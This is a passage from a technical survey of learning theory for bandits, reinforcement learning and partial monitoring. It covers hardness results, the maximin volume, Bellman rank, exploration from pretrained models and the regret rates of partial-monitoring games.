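Hanneke and Yang turn this into a bandit problem with two groups of actions. Each action in the first group stands for a finite set and pays (2 + P)/3, where P is the set's probability. Actions in the second group pay at most 1/3, but the reward of a randomly chosen one works like a random sample from the unknown distribution. The learner can therefore collect samples from the second group, and then has to pick a set from the first. Most of the proof shows that trying actions in the first group doesn't let the learner avoid the original problem.

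This class will not arise in practice. Its rewards have unlimited precision, and a "learner" here is any mathematical function from observations to actions, including functions that no computer could run. The result matters because it limits what a general theory can achieve. Hanneke and Yang conclude that there is probably no characterization of bandit learnability that is complete, explicit and simple. The depth of the best possible decision tree of queries is an easy complete characterization to give, but working out that depth is the learning problem itself.

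### No finitely checkable dimension works

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove a second negative result with a much simpler argument. It covers every dimension that is finitely checkable, meaning that if a class has dimension at least d, this can be proved using finitely many actions and the rewards that functions in the class give them. For example, to prove that a class has VC dimension at least 3, it is enough to show three points that functions in the class label in all eight possible ways. The Littlestone and eluder dimensions are also finitely checkable.

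The proof takes any such dimension and any class for which it is at least d:

1. Some finite set of actions proves that the dimension is at least d. Choose an action $x_0$ outside this set.
2. In every function f in the class, replace the reward of $x_0$ with a code for the best action under f, and leave all other rewards alone.
3. The dimension of the new class is still at least d, because the actions that proved it have the same rewards as before.
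4. A learner can now play $x_0$, read the code and play the action it names. Two queries are enough to find the best action.

A class can have an arbitrarily high eluder dimension and still be easy to learn. In the earlier example, only one of a million actions is rewarded, the eluder dimension is 999,999, and the learner needs about half a million tries on average. If we add an action whose reward encodes the number of the good action, paying 0.271828 if that number is 271,828, the learner needs only two queries. The eluder dimension is still at least 999,999.

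The eluder dimension had the same weakness in the example with 20 informative actions, and the theorem shows that every other finitely checkable dimension has it too. The argument works for finite classes as well and doesn't depend on unusual axioms. It doesn't apply to the DEC, which depends on all the actions at once.

### What noise changes

Both negative results rely on a single reward carrying a huge amount of information. Brukhim and colleagues show how much this matters, using a class with infinitely many ordinary actions and one informative action whose reward encodes the best ordinary action. One query of the informative action is enough to find the best action when there is no noise, but the class is not learnable with any amount of Gaussian noise. Among infinitely many codes between 0 and 1, some are arbitrarily close together, so no fixed number of noisy samples can tell them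 all apart.

With finitely many actions, noise makes the code less useful, but the code still narrows the search. Suppose there are a million ordinary actions, the codes are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. Playing the informative action 10,000 times gives its mean to within about 0.01, which leaves roughly 10,000 candidates to test. Testing every action would take on the order of a million queries. Brukhim and colleagues prove that the minimum number of queries needed in this problem is on the order of 10,000, up to logarithmic factors.

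### The generalized maximin volume

For noisy rewards, a simple characterization does exist. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, build on a quantity that they had introduced for stochastic bandits, the *generalized maximin volume*:

$$\gamma_{\mathcal{F},\alpha} = \sup_{p}\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{P}_{a\sim p}\Big(\sup_{a^*} f(a^*) - f(a) \le \alpha\Big).$$

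The learner chooses a distribution p over actions before seeing any data, and nature then picks the worst reward function for p. The volume is the probability that a single action drawn from p has a reward within α of the best action's. It is at least 1/A with A unrelated actions, and zero with one good action among infinitely many. Hanneke and Wang proved that, for stochastic bandits with arbitrary bounded noise, a class of reward functions is learnable exactly when the volume is positive for every α > 0.

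A positive volume is enough because the learner can draw enough actions at random that at least one is probably good, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the actions it drew. Suppose the actions are the settings of a dial from 0 to 1, and moving the dial changes the reward by at most the distance moved. Every setting is within 0.05 of one of the ten settings 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, so choosing among these uniformly at random gives a volume of at least 0.1 for α = 0.05. With any distribution that has this volume, 44 draws include a good action with probability at least 99%.

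For the other direction, suppose some algorithm learns the class in T rounds when rewards are 0 or 1 at random, with the right means. We can run it without an environment by answering each action with a fair coin flip. Whatever the true reward function is, the T flips have probability $2^{-T}$ of matching the rewards it would have produced. If they match, the algorithm behaves as it would with real rewards, so an action picked at random from its run is good with probability at least 1/2. The volume is therefore at least $2^{-T-1}$, which is tiny but positive.

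This argument breaks down for exact real-valued rewards, because guesses match them with probability zero. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove the characterization for Gaussian noise in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*. They likewise explain that it doesn't conflict with the undecidability result because Hanneke and Yang's proof requires noise-free rewards. If noise-free rewards can only be 0 or 1, guessing works again, and Hanneke and Yang show that a version of the volume determines learnability here too. For example, if at least half of the actions have reward 1, nine queries are enough for an expected loss of at most 0.01, however many actions there are.

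Hanneke and Wang show that if the actions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a positive volume implies that for every α, some finite list of actions contains a near-best one for every function in the class. So with noisy rewards and a countable set of actions, a learner can succeed only if it could have restricted itself to a finite list from the start.

### How many rounds learning takes

The volume gives much less information about how long learning takes. The number of rounds needed is at least of order $\ln(1/\gamma)$ and at most of order $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors and small changes in α. For a volume of one in a million and α = 0.1, that means between about 14 rounds and 100 million rounds.

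A better analysis cannot close this exponential gap if it uses only the volume. With a million unrelated actions, the volume is one in a million, and learning takes on the order of 100 million rounds. With linear rewards and $d = 15$ features, where the actions and the unknown coefficients can be any vectors of length at most 1, the volume for $\alpha = 0.1$ is again about one in a million, but learning takes only about $d^2/\alpha^2$ rounds, or 22,500. Trying a bad action in the linear problem still helps the learner find a good one, and the volume doesn't reflect this.

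Chen and colleagues narrow the gap by combining the volume with the DEC. Their *fractional covering number*, also known as the *decision dimension*, is defined for decision problems in general:

$$N(\mathcal{M},\alpha) = \inf_{p}\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}_{\pi\sim p}\big(f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) \le \alpha\big)}.$$

For bandits, this is one divided by the generalized maximin volume. Its logarithm measures how hard it is to identify a near-optimal decision, while the DEC measures how hard it is to explore. If $T_{\mathrm{DEC}}$ is the number of rounds that the DEC alone says are necessary, then for a convex model class (one that already contains all mixtures of its models) the true number lies between

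$$\max\{T_{\mathrm{DEC}},\, \ln N\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\mathrm{DEC}} \cdot \ln N,$$

up to constants, logarithmic factors and some technical conditions. The upper bound is at most the square of the lower one.

Earlier DEC bounds had $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ in place of $\ln N$. With ten unrelated actions, this change reduces a factor of about 10 to at most 2.3. The reduction is far larger for concave rewards in d dimensions, where the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class grows exponentially with d, while $\ln N$ grows roughly in proportion to d. The DEC and $\ln N$ together therefore give a much closer estimate of the number of rounds needed than either does alone, though the estimate can still be off quadratically, such as a thousand rounds instead of a million.

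### Adversarial rewards

Hanneke and Wang prove that a class is learnable against an adversary, with noisy rewards, exactly when the generalized maximin volume of its convex hull is positive for every α. Earlier adversarial bounds based on the DEC also depended on the convex hull, but they included the logarithm of the number of actions, so they gave no guarantee for infinite action sets.

One example separates the fixed and adversarial cases. The learner again chooses a setting on the dial, but the class now contains every function that gives a reward of 1 on exactly half of the dial and 0 on the other half. If the function is fixed, a random setting is good with probability 1/2, so the learner soon finds one. But an adversary can choose a secret setting and divide the rest of the dial into two halves. In each round it tosses a coin to decide which half gives 1, and the secret setting gives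 1 either way. Every other setting gives 1/2 on average, and the learner has no way to find the secret one, so its expected regret is T/2. The volume is 1/2 for the class and zero for its convex hull when α is below 1/2.

If the adversary fixes its whole sequence in advance, the learner can again draw a random set of actions and run a version of Exp3 on them. An adversary that reacts to the learner could see which actions are in the set and make them bad, so Hanneke and Wang instead run Exp3 on a finite list of distributions. In each round the algorithm picks a distribution and then draws a fresh action from it, which the adversary can't predict. They prove that a suitable list exists whenever the volume condition holds, so the same classes are learnable against both kinds of adversary.

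The list can be extremely long. If the relevant volume is 0.1 and the right distribution may miss the good actions 10% of the time, Hanneke and Wang's bound on the list's length is about $10^{1041}$. Their theorem shows that regret per round goes to zero but gives little idea of how fast, and they leave open which rates of regret are possible.

### Two queries but no fast algorithm

All these measures count rounds, not computing time. Brukhim and colleagues show that a problem can need few rounds but a lot of computing time. In the class they use, two queries always give enough information to identify the best action, but under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can find it.

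The class is built on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables. There are three kinds of action:

- One starting action pays between 1/4 and 1/2, and the digits of its reward encode a list of conditions.
- There are $2^n$ assignment actions, one for each assignment. If the conditions can be met, the first assignment that meets them pays an amount that encodes a number c. The others pay 0.
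- There are $2^n$ final actions. If the conditions can be met, number c pays 1 and the others pay 0.

If the conditions can't be met, every action except the starting one gives a reward of 0. A learner with unlimited computing power plays the starting action, works out the first assignment that meets the conditions, plays it and reads off c. The difficulty is the computation between these two queries. With 100 variables, checking every assignment at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

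A fast learner could be used to solve satisfiability. The solver would give the learner a list of conditions as the reward of the starting action, return 0 for everything else, and check whether the learner tries an assignment that meets the conditions. If such an assignment exists, a successful learner has to try one with reasonable probability, since otherwise it could only guess c among $2^n$ possibilities. A fast learner would therefore imply RP = NP, meaning that a fast randomized algorithm exists for every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

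The usual building blocks of a learning algorithm are all fast for this class. Finding a function that fits the data takes about $n^2$ steps, because until the learner finds the right assignment or final action, the data fit a function that gives reward 0 everywhere except at the starting action. Predicting rewards online with a bounded total error is equally fast, and so is finding the best action once the function is known. The prediction step of algorithms such as SquareCB and E2D is therefore easy, and few queries are needed, so the hard computation must be choosing what to query. With noise of variance 1, a similar class still has no fast algorithm unless RP = NP, even though it needs only about $n^2$ queries, up to logarithms.

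## Decisions with delayed consequences: reinforcement learning

In the problems so far, each reward followed its action immediately, and one round's action did not affect the next round. A doctor treating a chronic illness has a harder problem, because this month's drug changes the patient's condition next month, and it may take a year to see whether the treatment worked. Reinforcement learning is about choosing sequences of actions in problems like this.

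### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. At step h it sees a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h$ and moves to a new state, drawn from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$ that depends only on the current state and action. A policy chooses an action for every state and step, and its value $f(\pi)$ is its expected total reward in one episode. If the learner uses policy $\pi_t$ in episode t and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the regret is

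$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f(\pi^*) - f(\pi_t)\big).$$

We assume the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1. With H = 1, the problem is a contextual bandit whose contexts are the states.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy by working backwards. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step h onward if the learner takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. This function satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

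$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h + \max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a') \;\big|\; s_h = s,\, a_h = a\,\big],$$

with $Q^*_{H+1} = 0$, and the best policy always takes the action with the largest $Q^*$. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, this means computing 400 numbers instead of comparing $2^{200}$ policies.

### The combination lock

When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to explore, and random exploration can fail completely. Foster and Rakhlin give the classic example of a combination lock. At each of 20 steps, one of two actions moves the learner to the next position and the other ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for taking 20 correct actions in a row.

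A random policy opens this lock with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. Epsilon-greedy does no better, because until the first success every action has an average reward of 0, so the learner has no basis for preferring one action over another. In a bandit, epsilon-greedy's regret only grows faster than UCB's, but here it is exponential in H.

Yet the lock has only 20 positions. A learner that remembers which action ended the episode at each position needs at most 20 failures to open it. To do this, it must deliberately return to the furthest position it has reached and try a new action there.

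### UCB-VI

The UCB-VI algorithm explores in this way. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it by combining upper confidence bounds with backward planning. Foster and Rakhlin analyse a simple version for S states and A actions, in which the learner knows the rewards but not the transitions. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

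1. For each step, state and action, it estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P_h$ by the frequencies of the next states it has seen.
2. It computes a bonus $b_h(s,a) = 2\sqrt{\ln(2SAHT/\delta)/n_h(s,a)}$, where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action a in state s at step h.
3. Working back from the last step, it computes
$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{1,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\bar Q_{h+1}(s',a') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}.$$
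4. It plays one episode, always taking the action with the largest $\bar Q_h$.

The backward pass carries the bonuses to earlier steps. A familiar action at step 1 looks attractive if it leads towards a state at step 15 that the learner has rarely visited, so the learner plans whole routes to such states.

On the lock, with a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, an action's bonus falls below 1 after about 97 tries. The correct action always has $\bar Q = 1$, so UCB-VI takes each wrong action at most 97 times. It fails in fewer than 2,000 episodes, while the random policy fails in nearly all of the million.

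The regret proof resembles the one for UCB. With high probability, $\bar Q$ is never below $Q^*$. When this holds, the loss in an episode is at most the total amount by which $\bar Q$ violates the Bellman equation at the states and actions the learner visits. These violations shrink as the learner collects data, and summing them over all episodes gives regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

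The optimal rate is $\sqrt{HSAT}$, and a lower bound of the same order holds for every algorithm. This is the bandit rate $\sqrt{AT}$ with each combination of step, state and action counted as a separate action. For ten states, two actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the optimal rate gives 20,000, compared with about 283,000 for the simple version, ignoring constants and logarithms in both.

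Azar and colleagues closed this kind of gap with two ideas. First, the learner needs an accurate estimate only of the expected value of the next state, a single number, rather than of all S transition probabilities. Second, the bonus can depend on how much that value varies. The variances at the separate steps add up to at most the variance of the whole episode's reward, so the sum of the bonuses grows like $\sqrt{H}$ instead of H. Their analysis assumes that the transitions are the same at every step, which makes the optimal rate smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

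Their bound reaches the optimal rate only after about $H^3S^3A$ steps. In the example with ten states, that is 800,000 episodes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present refined methods that avoid most of this initial period. They report that algorithms that estimate the transitions can be optimal even with very little data, while standard versions of Q-learning, which estimates $Q^*$ directly, are not. It is an open question whether any method that estimates $Q^*$ directly can be optimal in all regimes and still use less memory.

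### Why realizability is not enough

A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so a bound that grows with the number of states $S$ is useless. The learner has to generalize across states, for example by starting from a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate functions that contains $Q^*$.

Realizability was enough for low regret in contextual bandits with a few actions, but it isn't enough in MDPs, even with two actions. Suppose each sequence of 20 choices leads to its own final state, and only one of the million or so final states gives a reward. The class needs one model per final state, so $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ is only about 14. But the problem is equivalent to a bandit with about a million unrelated actions, which the learner has to search through.

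Suppose instead that $Q^*_h(s,a)$ is a linear function of d known features of the state and action. In a bandit, this assumption gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz et al., 2020) proves that in an MDP the learner can still need a number of trials exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if it can query a simulator. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang et al., 2021) gives a simpler construction for online learning, in which the problem is exponentially hard even though the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin.

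Their construction uses the fact that a space of d dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are all nearly perpendicular to each other. Each action gets one such direction, and the direction of one special action supplies the unknown coefficients of $Q^*$. Every ordinary action ends the episode with probability at least 1/4, and before the last step its reward doesn't depend on which action is special. The learner can therefore find the special action only by happening to try it, out of exponentially many actions, or by reaching the last step. With 50 steps, fewer than one episode in a million reaches the last step.

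Linear regression fails here because the learner has no measurements of $Q^*$ to fit. In a linear bandit, every reward is a noisy measurement of the unknown function. But $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward that follows if the learner acts optimally from then on, and the learner can't measure that until it knows how to act optimally.

The difficulty depends on episodes being long and transitions being random. Weisz and colleagues also give a method whose number of queries grows like $d^{H+1}$, which is manageable when episodes have two or three steps. For deterministic transitions and a linear $Q^*$, Foster and colleagues list the optimal regret as only order $d$, ignoring its dependence on $H$.

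### Low-rank MDPs

A stronger assumption makes the problem tractable. In a *low-rank MDP*, the transition probabilities themselves are linear in the features,

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle,$$

and so are the mean rewards. The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$. For any function Q, even a wrong one, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is then linear in $\phi(s,a)$. The learner can estimate it by least squares from the rewards and next states it has seen, without knowing how to act optimally.

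LSVI-UCB does this at each step, working backwards, and adds the same bonus as LinUCB. Its regret is of order $H\sqrt{d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten features and 20 steps, regret per episode falls to 0.1 after about 40 million episodes (ignoring constants). That is slow, but the number of episodes does not depend on the number of states, which can be infinite.

### Bellman rank

*Bellman rank* extends this to nonlinear functions. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate function Q, define the *Bellman residual*

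$$\mathcal{E}_h(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[Q_h(s_h,a_h)] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a') + r_h],$$

which is the average amount by which Q violates the Bellman equation at step h when the learner follows $\pi$. For $Q^*$ it is always zero. Now picture a huge table for each step, with a row for every policy, a column for every candidate and the residuals as entries. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these H tables. If it is d, every residual is an inner product $\langle X_h(\pi), W_h(Q)\rangle$ of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate.

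The BiLinUCB algorithm takes advantage of this. It picks the remaining candidate Q that predicts the highest reward from the start of the episode. It follows that candidate's greedy policy for a batch of episodes, uses the data to estimate the residuals of all candidates, and eliminates those whose residuals are too large. Since the chosen candidate's prediction is optimistic, the policy's loss is at most the sum of that candidate's residuals over the H steps. So if the policy is far from optimal, at least one of these residuals is large, and the algorithm eliminates the candidate.

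The rank limits how often such a surprise can happen. Suppose for simplicity that the learner measures residuals exactly. A surviving candidate has residual zero under every earlier policy, so $W_h(Q)$ is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors $X_h$. If its residual at step h under its own policy isn't zero, that policy's vector must be linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most d vectors can be linearly independent at each step, so at most Hd policies can surprise the learner. With 20 steps and rank 10, the limit is 200 policies, regardless of the number of states and candidates.

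With noisy data, BiLinUCB needs on the order of $H^4d^2\ln|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the same example, with 1,000 candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 11 billion episodes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is too large to be useful for planning an experiment.

Many tractable problems have low Bellman rank. If both $Q^*$ and the best value in each state are linear in d known features, the rank is at most 2d, although linearity of $Q^*$ alone is not enough. A variant of the definition covers *block MDPs*, where a few hidden states generate complex observations, such as a robot's position generating camera images. Under this variant, the rank is at most the number of hidden states, even though the learner never sees them and doesn't know which observations come from the same state.

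### Other structural conditions

Several later conditions relax or replace Bellman rank. Some require *Bellman completeness*, which means that putting any candidate from $\mathcal{Q}$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a member of $\mathcal{Q}$. The table omits constants, logarithms and powers of H. In each row, d is the dimension or coefficient that the condition defines, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the learner's class of models or value functions.

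| Condition | What it assumes | What it covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank MDP | Transitions and rewards are linear in d known features | Small MDPs, with d = SA | Regret $\sqrt{d^3T}$ |
| Bellman rank | The tables of Bellman residuals have rank at most d | Low-rank MDPs, block MDPs, linear control with quadratic costs | $d^2\ln\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Bilinear classes | An inner product of d-dimensional vectors bounds the error, which need not be a Bellman residual | Low Bellman rank and some classes of transition models | $d^2\ln\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
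| Bellman eluder dimension | Residuals have a small eluder dimension over the state distributions that policies produce; completeness | Low Bellman rank and classes with a small eluder dimension | Regret $\sqrt{dT\ln\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert}$ |
| Generalized eluder coefficient | Small errors on past data limit the total error on new policies | Most of the classes above and some problems with hidden states | Regret $\sqrt{dT\ln\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ |
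| Coverability | Some distribution gives every state and action at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it; completeness | Small, low-rank and block MDPs | Regret $\sqrt{CT\ln\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert}$ |

Unlike the other conditions, coverability has a definition that doesn't involve the candidate functions. In a small MDP, the uniform distribution gives C = SA. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution, only that one exists. According to Foster and Rakhlin, coverability holds for some problems with high Bellman rank and fails for others with low Bellman rank, and no known condition holds for every learnable class.

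### What the DEC adds

All the conditions in the table are sufficient for learning, but a problem that violates them may still be easy. The decision-estimation coefficient also gives lower bounds. Foster and colleagues use it to recover both the $\sqrt{HSAT}$ lower bound for small MDPs and the exponential lower bound for a linear $Q^*$. For low-rank MDPs it gives only $\sqrt{dT}$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, as it is for linear bandits.

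They also prove that the DEC of a class with Bellman rank d is at most of order $H^2d/\gamma$, so E2D has regret of order $H\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal{M}|}$ without requiring completeness. But $\mathcal{M}$ consists of models of the whole environment. In a low-rank MDP, $\mu_h$ can be almost anything, so $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ can be far larger than $\ln|\mathcal{Q}|$. A version of E2D that estimates only value functions avoids this problem, but its regret grows like $T^{3/4}$.

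For small MDPs, E2D also gives an alternative to UCB-VI. Foster and Rakhlin apply inverse gap weighting to a *policy cover* instead of to all policies, because the number of policies is exponential in S and H. The cover has one policy for each combination of step, state and action, chosen to reach that combination often without losing much reward. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, the cover has 400 policies.

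### Efficient computation

UCB-VI and LSVI-UCB run quickly, but BiLinUCB must search its remaining candidates for the most optimistic one, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general. Recent work has focused on this problem.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) studies problems where the class of linear functions is Bellman complete. This assumption is weaker than low rank, and the LSVI-UCB approach doesn't work under it. The LSVI-UCB bonus isn't linear in the features, so adding it may make the right-hand side of the Bellman equation nonlinear too. Optimism over the whole class avoids bonuses but requires solving an intractable optimization problem.

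Their algorithm doesn't use optimism. For each step, it finds up to d policies such that every other policy's average feature vector is a linear combination of theirs with bounded coefficients. Data from these policies are enough to estimate the value function in every direction that a policy's average features can take. If the transitions are deterministic and the learner can find the action that maximizes a given linear function, the number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial in d, H and $1/\varepsilon$, even with a very large set of actions. For random transitions, the best earlier method takes time exponential in the number of actions.

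Other researchers measure computation by the number of calls to standard routines. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) counts calls to supervised learning in an algorithm for low-rank MDPs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier method for small MDPs that fits its transition model only on the order of $H\ln\ln T$ times, or about 50 times in a million episodes of 20 steps. The number of planning calls in that method still grows with S and A, and the paper aims to remove this dependence.

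### Exploration from a pretrained model

Foster and Rakhlin observe that, unlike SquareCB, provably efficient exploration methods for reinforcement learning have not entered practice in any robust form. They suggest that learning from scratch, with only a function class as prior knowledge, may be too hard.

One alternative is to learn how to explore before a reward is specified. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploring a small MDP well enough for every possible reward takes about S times as many samples as exploring it for a single reward, but the learner has to do it only once. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) trains a policy to visit as much of the state space as possible. In two controlled environments, the trained policy needed about a tenth as many samples to cover all the states.

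For language models, the starting point is a pretrained model that already produces plausible answers. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and the pretrained model is the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. They measure the quality of the pretrained model by its *coverage*,

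$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy under this objective. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the pretrained model produces once in a million tries, C is about a million.

Their results distinguish the amount of feedback a learner needs from the amount of computation. For policies defined by d linear features, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries are enough, however bad the coverage is. But the learner must draw at least on the order of $\min\{C, e^{R/\beta}\}$ samples from the model, where R is the largest possible reward. The $e^{R/\beta}$ term appears because the penalty prevents $\pi^*_\beta$ from making any response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. So without good coverage, the learner still needs few reward queries, but it can't find good responses in a reasonable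 time.

Their SpannerSampling algorithm is efficient in both respects when coverage is good. It draws many responses from the pretrained model and collects rewards for only an informative selection of them. This suits problems like theorem proving, where generating an attempt can take much less work than checking it. They also prove that methods that explore only with the policies being trained can't match this feedback efficiency in polynomial time.

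A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during ordinary training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the gradient method on which the common algorithms PPO and GRPO build. The paper constructs an example in which the pretrained model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, so drawing 30 responses and keeping the best would find it with probability above 99%. But REINFORCE first makes the best response exponentially unlikely, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover.

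This can happen while the expected reward keeps rising. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, another has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and the rest of the probability is spread over many worthless responses. The gradient for each response is proportional to its probability, so training promotes the second response faster than the best one, and the best one loses probability. Once a response is very rare, its gradient nearly vanishes.

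Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty for departing from the pretrained model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is too weak to stop the collapse. They instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest trained one, so that each stage makes a small, safe improvement. For linear policies on fixed pretrained features, they prove that variants of PPO and GRPO with these resets reach near-optimal reward, and that the number of samples and gradient steps required depends on the original model's coverage. Unlike SpannerSampling, these methods need a reward for every response they train on, so worse coverage also increases the amount of feedback they need.

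## Learning when the reward is not shown

In all the problems so far, the learner observed the reward of the action it took. A spam filter may not observe its reward. If it puts a message in the spam folder and the recipient never looks there, the filter gets no feedback on whether the message was spam, but a mistake still adds to its regret.

### Partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* is a general model of such problems. In each round the learner takes an action and the environment picks an outcome, which stays hidden. The learner then sees a signal. It knows from the start which loss and which signal each combination of action and outcome produces. Bandit feedback is the special case in which the signal is the loss.

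Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, give the example of a spam filter that can ask for a message's true label at a cost of c:

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 1 | 0 | None |
| Spam folder | 0 | 1 | None |
| Ask | c | c | The true label |

If a share p of the messages is spam, sending every message to the inbox gives an average loss of p per message, sending every message to the spam folder gives 1 − p, and asking every time gives c. With c = 0.2, asking is the best fixed action when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With c = 0.7, asking is never best, because for any p one of the other two actions has an average loss of 0.5 or less.

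To find the best action, the learner only has to estimate the differences between the actions' losses. A driver who learns each day how much faster one route was than another can choose well without knowing how long either took. The learner also only has to compare *neighbours*. Two actions are neighbours if a small change in the outcome probabilities can shift the best choice directly from one to the other. With c = 0.2, asking is a neighbour of both the inbox and the spam folder. With c = 0.7, the inbox and the spam folder are neighbours of each other.

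Write $L(a,o)$ for the loss and $\Phi(a,o)$ for the signal when the learner takes action a and the outcome is o. A game is *globally observable* if for every pair of neighbours a and b there is a function v such that

$$L(a,o) - L(b,o) = \sum_{k} v\big(k, \Phi(k,o)\big) \quad \text{for every outcome } o,$$

where k runs over all the actions. The game is *locally observable* if v needs only the signals from a and b themselves (and from any action that is also best whenever a and b tie for best).

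With c = 0.2, putting a message in the inbox loses 0.8 more than asking if the message is spam and 0.2 less if it isn't. The learner can calculate this difference from the label, which it sees by asking. Asking is one of the two actions being compared, so the game is locally observable. With c = 0.7, the learner has to compare the inbox with the spam folder, and neither gives a signal. It can compare them only by asking, so the game is globally but not locally observable.

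As in Exp3, the learner divides the value of v by the probability of the action it took, which makes its estimates correct on average.

### The classification theorem

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has one of four rates of minimax regret:

| Game | Minimax regret, up to constants and logarithms | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 | Asking is free |
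| Locally observable | $\sqrt{T}$ | c is above 0 and at most 1/2 |
| Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | c is above 1/2 |
| Not globally observable | $T$ | The filter can't ask |

In the last case, an adversary can toss a coin at the start and make either every message spam or none. The filter never gets a signal, so it loses T/2 on average, while always choosing the better folder would lose nothing.

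No finite game has a rate in between, such as $T^{0.6}$. In 2001 Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer proved an upper bound of order $T^{3/4}$ for learnable games, but the classification was not complete until 2018. The last games to be classified had actions that are never the only best choice but can still be informative. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed a logarithmic factor from the bound for locally observable games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) found the same four rates for finitely many actions with linear rewards, but left the classification open for continuous actions.

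### Why bought information costs $T^{2/3}$

Suppose asking for a label incurs a loss of 0.7 and the share of spam is either $0.5 + \varepsilon$ or $0.5 - \varepsilon$. Finding out which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and each label incurs about 0.2 more loss than putting the message in the better folder. A learner that doesn't ask for these labels has to guess the better folder. A wrong guess adds $2\varepsilon$ to the loss per message, so the learner's expected regret is $\varepsilon T$. The regret is therefore roughly the smaller of $0.2/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon T$.

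Over a million messages, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is easy because the learner can get enough labels with 20 units of loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, guessing adds only 1,000 units of loss. The hardest value is about 0.006, where getting enough labels and guessing each add about 5,800. Over $T$ messages, the two losses are equal when $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

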